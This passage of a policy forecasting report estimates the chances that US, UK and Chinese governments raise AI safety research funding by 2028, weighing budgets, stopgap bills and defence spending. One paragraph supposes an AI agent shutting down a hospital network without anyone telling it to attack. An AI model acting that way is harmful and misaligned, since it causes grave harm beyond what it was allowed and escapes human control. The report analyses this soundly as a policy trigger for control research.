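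In Britain, a second reordering has perhaps a 3 percent chance of happening by March 2029, because doubling the safety institute's share again would take far more money than the government has planned. In China, there is about a 2 percent chance that by the end of 2028 the State Council will replace the 2017 plan with one that puts safety first. China is more likely to double its safety research funding, but outsiders would have no way to see it.

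### What would change the estimate

| If this happens | The 13 percent becomes roughly |
| --- | --- |
| An AI system acting on its own, with nobody misusing it, causes deaths or very large losses before mid-2027 | 35% |
| The fiscal 2028 request or a House draft has a separate line for AI safety research of $50 million or more | 40% |
| An auditor hired under the accord says publicly that it can't assess a leading model | 18% |
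| Congress funds fiscal 2028 with a year-long stopgap | 4% |
| The summer 2027 memo again omits safety research | 10% |

An incident's effect on research funding would depend as much on its cause as on its size. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital network, the obvious response would be to fund cyber defence and police. If an AI agent caused the same shutdown without anyone telling it to attack anything, that would be almost enough by itself to justify funding control research.

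A year-long stopgap funding bill would do more damage than any hostile official, because it would block a new programme however much support it had. Congress has struggled to avoid stopgaps lately, and having a Democratic Congress and a Republican president won't make that easier.

### If security and competition gain instead

Alarm about AI will most likely raise spending on things other than AI safety research. There is an estimated 80 percent chance that, by September 2028, new yearly federal funding for AI in defence, cybersecurity and science will be at least ten times new funding for safety research.

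Much of that money is already moving. Skinner (2026) reported that the Energy Department had announced 278 awards sharing up to $5 billion in the first round of the Genesis Mission, or up to about $18 million each on average. An award of that size would be nearly twice CAISI's whole allotment for 2026. The Pentagon agreed in May 2026 to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies AI research, along with quantum and weather research, by the need to "enhance American competitiveness".

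The budget also favours this result. The House wants to cut nondefence spending and increase defence spending, so a new civilian research programme would compete with existing science for a shrinking sum, much as pandemic preparedness did in 2021, while a military programme could grow with the Pentagon's budget. The cryptography findings also favour it, because the natural responses are to replace the weak algorithms and keep the methods from rivals, and neither involves studying why a model behaves as it does.

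Defence money could still pay for safety research. The 2025 Action Plan argued that the armed forces can't rely on systems they don't understand, and an official who accepted that could fund interpretability and control research. This may be the most promising way to reorder research funding under this administration. But the Pentagon would choose the problems and could keep the results secret, so university researchers and the companies' new auditors might never see them.
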